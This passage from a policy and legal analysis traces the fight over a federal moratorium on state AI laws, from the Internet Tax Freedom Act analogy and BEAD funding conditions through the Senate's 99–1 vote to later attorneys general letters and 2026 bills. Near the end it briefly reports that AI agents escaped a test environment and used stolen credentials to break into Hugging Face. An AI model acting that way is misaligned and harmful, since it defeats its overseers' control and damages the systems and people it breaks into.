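His argument is weaker where no private company is involved. Goodman mentions a Texas bill that would have required state agencies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. A federal ban on enforcing that rule would mostly have told Texas how to run its own agencies, so a court might have upheld the moratorium for companies but rejected it for state agencies. The Supreme Court has never considered a ban this broad accompanied by so little federal law, so nobody could be confident of the result.

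### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The closest test of Riggs's theory is a moratorium that Congress did pass, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The Multistate Tax Commission (2026) explains that in the 1990s, the internet's interstate nature seemed to expose it to disruptive state and local taxes. Senators warned in 1997 of "30,000 different pairs of hands" reaching into the pockets of people doing business online, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Internet Tax Freedom Still Matters Today*.

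The act bars taxes on internet access and also multiple taxes on electronic commerce, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) defines as taxes by two states on essentially the same transaction with no credit for tax paid to the other. It also bars discriminatory taxes, which single out online trade. States can still impose general taxes, much as the AI moratorium's exception allowed generally applicable laws.

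The tax ban was much narrower than the ten-year AI moratorium and initially lasted only three years, which Goodman considers a plausible period for Congress to learn about a new technology. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on state AI regulation in a June 2026 draft, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* (2026). But Congress extended the tax ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

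The tax law may also be unconstitutional after *Murphy*. Hemel argued in *Justice Alito, State Tax Hero?* (2018) that the Court's reasoning would invalidate it, because it bars states from imposing certain taxes and does not regulate private actors. Under Riggs's theory, it would be upheld as conferring a right not to pay such taxes.

Courts still enforce the Internet Tax Freedom Act. In August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court held that the act preempted the state's tax on digital advertising, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Ad Tax on Constitutional and ITFA Grounds* (2026). One state tribunal cannot settle the constitutional question, but the act has displaced state taxes since 1998 without putting a federal tax in their place. That makes it harder to argue that Congress must always regulate when it preempts.

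### Tying the ban to federal money

The constitutional question changed in June 2025, when senators attached the moratorium to BEAD, a federal broadband fund of about $42 billion. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes an additional $500 million for states that complied with the ban. Congress can often pay states to do what it cannot order them to do. In 1987, for example, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21.

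Congress cannot use funding conditions to coerce states. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which was more than a tenth of the average state's budget, for refusing to expand the program. *Algorithmic Supremacy*, a law firm's analysis of the moratorium, describes coercion as leaving a state with "no choice but to accept the conditions".

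Whether the Senate's condition was coercive depends first on how much money was at stake. Supporters said only the new $500 million was at stake, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*. That averages about $10 million a state, which any state could afford to refuse. Writing for a conservative outlet, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) warned in *Senate’s Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* that the Commerce Department could also take back broadband money it had already promised. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely read the text as covering the whole fund.

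Even the whole fund was a one-time program much smaller than Medicaid, so its size alone would probably not have made the condition coercive. States would have had a better argument about timing, because they had planned their broadband projects under one set of terms, and in the Medicaid case the Court had objected to Congress changing the terms after states had joined.

There was also a dispute about whether states could avoid the ban by refusing the money. The Center for American Progress' *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* argued that the draft of 5 June contained a separate ban that bound every state. If so, the funding condition would not have saved that ban, whose validity would again have depended on *Murphy*.

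Arnold and Bullock found a related problem in the later text, which probably let companies sue to block a state from enforcing its AI laws, as airlines can under the 1978 act. That would have helped the moratorium under *Murphy*, because a company that can invoke the ban in court appears to hold a federal right. But it created a problem under the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget provisions out of reconciliation bills, since a right for outside companies is hard to describe as a condition of a grant to a state. Arnold and Bullock suggested making the loss of new BEAD money the only penalty. Companies would then have had no right to enforce, and a state willing to give up the money could have kept enforcing its AI laws.

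## How the Senate came to vote 99–1, and what followed

The House moratorium would probably not have survived in the Senate as written. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a non-budget provision, which is then removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on what the rule allows. A plain ban on enforcing state laws costs the federal government nothing, and Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, said it would likely have broken the rule.

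Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition of federal funding. His 5 June text added $500 million to the BEAD broadband fund and required states to pause their AI laws to qualify (Roll Call, 2025). The Commerce Department could also have taken back BEAD money from states that broke the terms. Twenty-seven House Democrats wrote that this still "plainly violates the Byrd rule", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Dems Don’t Want BEAD Money Conditioned on AI Moratorium*.

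The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, disagreed and ruled in Cruz's favor on 22 June, according to Mintz (2025), another law firm. By then Cruz had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. He had also set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision pass her review, and parts of it now had a small budget cost of their own.

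### $500 million or $42 billion

The senators then argued over how much money a state would risk by keeping its AI laws. Cruz's office said the pause would bind only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text put the entire $42 billion fund at risk.

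Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the new text also applied to the original BEAD money. The federal government had already committed this money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. The text blocked further commitments "under this section", which she read as the whole BEAD program. On her reading, Utah could not have passed on its $317 million allocation until it stopped enforcing its chatbot disclosure rule, even if it wanted none of the new $500 million.

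Cantwell had the better argument about the wording, whatever Cruz intended, and Arnold and Bullock read it the same way.

MacDonough reopened her review in the last week of June. She was concerned about the same ambiguity, according to one source in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the ban, called her decision to reopen the review "unusual but wonderful". But on 27 June she confirmed that the provision met the Byrd rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Opponents now needed a Senate floor vote to remove it.

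### What the attorneys general did in June

On 18 June Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Nick Brown of Washington held a virtual press conference with Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Each attorney general appeared with a senator from his own state and party. Skrmetti said a ten-year ban would leave people "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Blackburn defended the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law that protects performers against unauthorized copies of their voices, including copies made with AI.

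Five days later, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont wrote to the Senate's leaders with the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). All six had signed the May letter. They objected to the ban whether Congress imposed it outright or attached it to federal money, as Cruz now proposed.

Their letter was mostly about privacy. The signatories feared that people would lose the right to opt out of profiling, which more than a dozen states had granted. As evidence that states build on each other's laws, they noted that in 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and that every state now has one. They added that federal health and financial privacy laws let states set stricter rules.

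### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Cruz had good reason to negotiate with Blackburn. Even if all 47 Democrats and allied independents voted to strike the ban, they would need four Republican votes. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four leading Republican opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Without Blackburn, the vote might have been a 50–50 tie, which would have defeated the amendment.

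On 25 June Blackburn, Hawley and Paul signed a letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to drop the provision, a source told Axios. Cruz also took Blackburn into a side room for about 20 minutes after a committee hearing that morning. Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise on 29 June.

The deal, amendment 2602 (Congressional Record, 2025), cut the ban to five years. It let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's rights over their name, image, voice or likeness. It did not restore the House exemption for laws with criminal penalties.

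The deal also largely settled the money dispute in Cruz's favor, because it applied the ban only to states that received some of the new $500 million. But a state that took the money and then broke the terms could have lost its older BEAD grants too. Cantwell warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who supported the deal, could pressure states into taking the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans.

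| Version | Length | States bound |
|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 10 years | All |
| Senate, 5 June | 10 years | Those receiving BEAD money; critics said all |
| Senate, 25 June | 10 years | Those taking the new $500 million, according to Cruz; those receiving any BEAD money, according to Cantwell |
| Cruz–Blackburn, 29 June | 5 years | Those receiving any of the new $500 million |

The main problem was that the exemptions were conditional. A state could enforce one of the listed laws against AI only if it did so "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase the amendment did not define.

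The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* sets out Cantwell's objections, citing a lawsuit in which dozens of attorneys general accuse Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. Meta's recommendation algorithms would probably count as automated decision systems, so the company could have argued that the suit placed an undue burden on them. Cantwell also said that states and parents would have to prove the burden was acceptable. She probably overstated that point, because the amendment did not assign the burden of proof and courts usually place it on the party claiming preemption. Companies could still have argued undue burden in case after case.

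Opposition came from both left and right. The consumer group Public Citizen called the deal "a clever Trojan horse", while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis said it contained a "semi-truck sized" loophole, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Writers Guild of America East also opposed it, according to the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

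Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, about a day after announcing it. She told Axios that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Cruz instead blamed "outside interests", including China, California's governor and the head of a teachers' union. Blackburn's explanation is more convincing, because people who wanted to protect children and artists had objected to the exemptions written for them.

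### The vote

Just after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during an all-night series of votes on the budget bill, Cruz withdrew the compromise. He suggested that the Senate remove the moratorium by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

She and Cantwell had proposed amendment 2814, whose entire text was "Strike section 40012." The Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged the 99–1 result at 4:24 a.m. The Congressional Record lists the vote, record vote 363, under 30 June because the Senate was still in the previous day's session.

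Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the ban. He did not speak on the amendment. Loyalty to the budget bill is unlikely to explain his vote, because he voted against the whole bill later that day.

Cruz voted to strike his own provision, though he still supported it. On the floor he said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. He had lost Blackburn and probably the majority he needed, so a vote to keep the ban would have put Republicans on record supporting an unpopular measure that was going to fail anyway. Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation* reported after the vote that he had threatened to bring the ban back.

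Opposition to preemption was therefore weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. Republican leaders in both chambers and the White House had initially backed the moratorium. Before the deal, senators' public positions suggested about 51 votes to remove the moratorium, if every Democrat voted to remove it. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily", but that count suggests a much closer vote.

Blackburn herself was open to preemption. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), she defended the states' right to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on child safety, digital likenesses and privacy. This was close to the attorneys general's position in May, though she was more willing than they had been to say that federal law should eventually replace state law.

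### Who persuaded the Republicans

Both sponsors of the winning amendment credited the attorneys general. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell named the 40 signatories, 17 Republican governors, and groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. Blackburn also named the governors and attorneys general, but put the number of attorneys general at 37.

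The governors probably influenced undecided Republican senators more than the attorneys general did. They belonged to the same party and supported the rest of the bill, so Cruz could not easily dismiss their objection as an attack on President Trump's agenda. They wrote on 27 June, just before the decisive negotiations, when the attorneys general's letter was already six weeks old. Most of the attorneys general who signed that letter were Democrats. But the attorneys general had objected early, and Skrmetti had a direct connection to Blackburn. No senator is known to have changed position because of the attorneys general's letter.

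More than 260 state legislators also wrote to Congress, according to MeriTalk. So did a group of parents whose children had died after online harms, including Megan Garcia, whose son's death had led to the lawsuit against Character.AI. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes her warning that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity".

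The music industry's influence is easiest to see in the conduct of Blackburn, whose reversal ended the deal. She defended the ELVIS Act at the June press conference, negotiated an exemption for voices and likenesses, and spoke about entertainers again before the final vote. She mentioned artists and children more consistently than any other group, which suggests that their advocates mattered a good deal to her.

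Conservative activists lobbied Trump as well as the Senate. Mike Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, thought Republican hostility to large technology companies had decided the outcome. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, now said she would oppose it if the ban stayed in.

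### Preemption returns

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders again through the National Association of Attorneys General. New York's Letitia James led the letter with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The attorneys general repeated their arguments from May and emphasized chatbots' conversations with children.

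The new coalition was slightly smaller and less Republican, with 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three territories, compared with 23, 15 and two in May. Five Republican offices dropped out (Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia) and Idaho joined. Trump's open support for a ban may have made some Republicans more reluctant to sign. Colorado was the only Democratic office missing, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, sent Congress his own letter.

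Congress left the ban out of the defense bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose access to BEAD money left over after paying for broadband networks. The order revived part of the funding threat that the Senate had rejected in July, though it also called for federal legislation that would leave state child safety laws in place. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado four months after the order.

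### The September 2026 letter and the bills in Congress

On 24 September 2026, a group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the group as a bipartisan coalition of 26. *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (Lund, 2026) counts 23 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, a total of 25.

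By either count, this was the smallest of the three coalitions. At least 14 states that had signed in May 2025 did not join. But the letters made different requests, so the lower number is not evidence that support for state authority had fallen. In 2025 an attorney general only had to oppose a ban. The 2026 letter called for federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to AI incidents, development at an "intentional pace", and a continuing role for states. Attorneys general still formed a larger coalition on a narrower subject in November 2026, when 45 of them pressed Congress to protect children online.

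The attorneys general's concerns had also widened. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The letter cited this and incidents involving Anthropic and Meta. In June 2025 Brown had spoken mainly about protecting residents, but he now warned of "potentially existential risks", according to KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026).

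Some members of Congress have since moved toward what the attorneys general wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

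- the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, who had proposed a three-year ban on state regulation with Jay Obernolte in June;
- the MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, which would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Any of these would probably need 60 votes in the Senate. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
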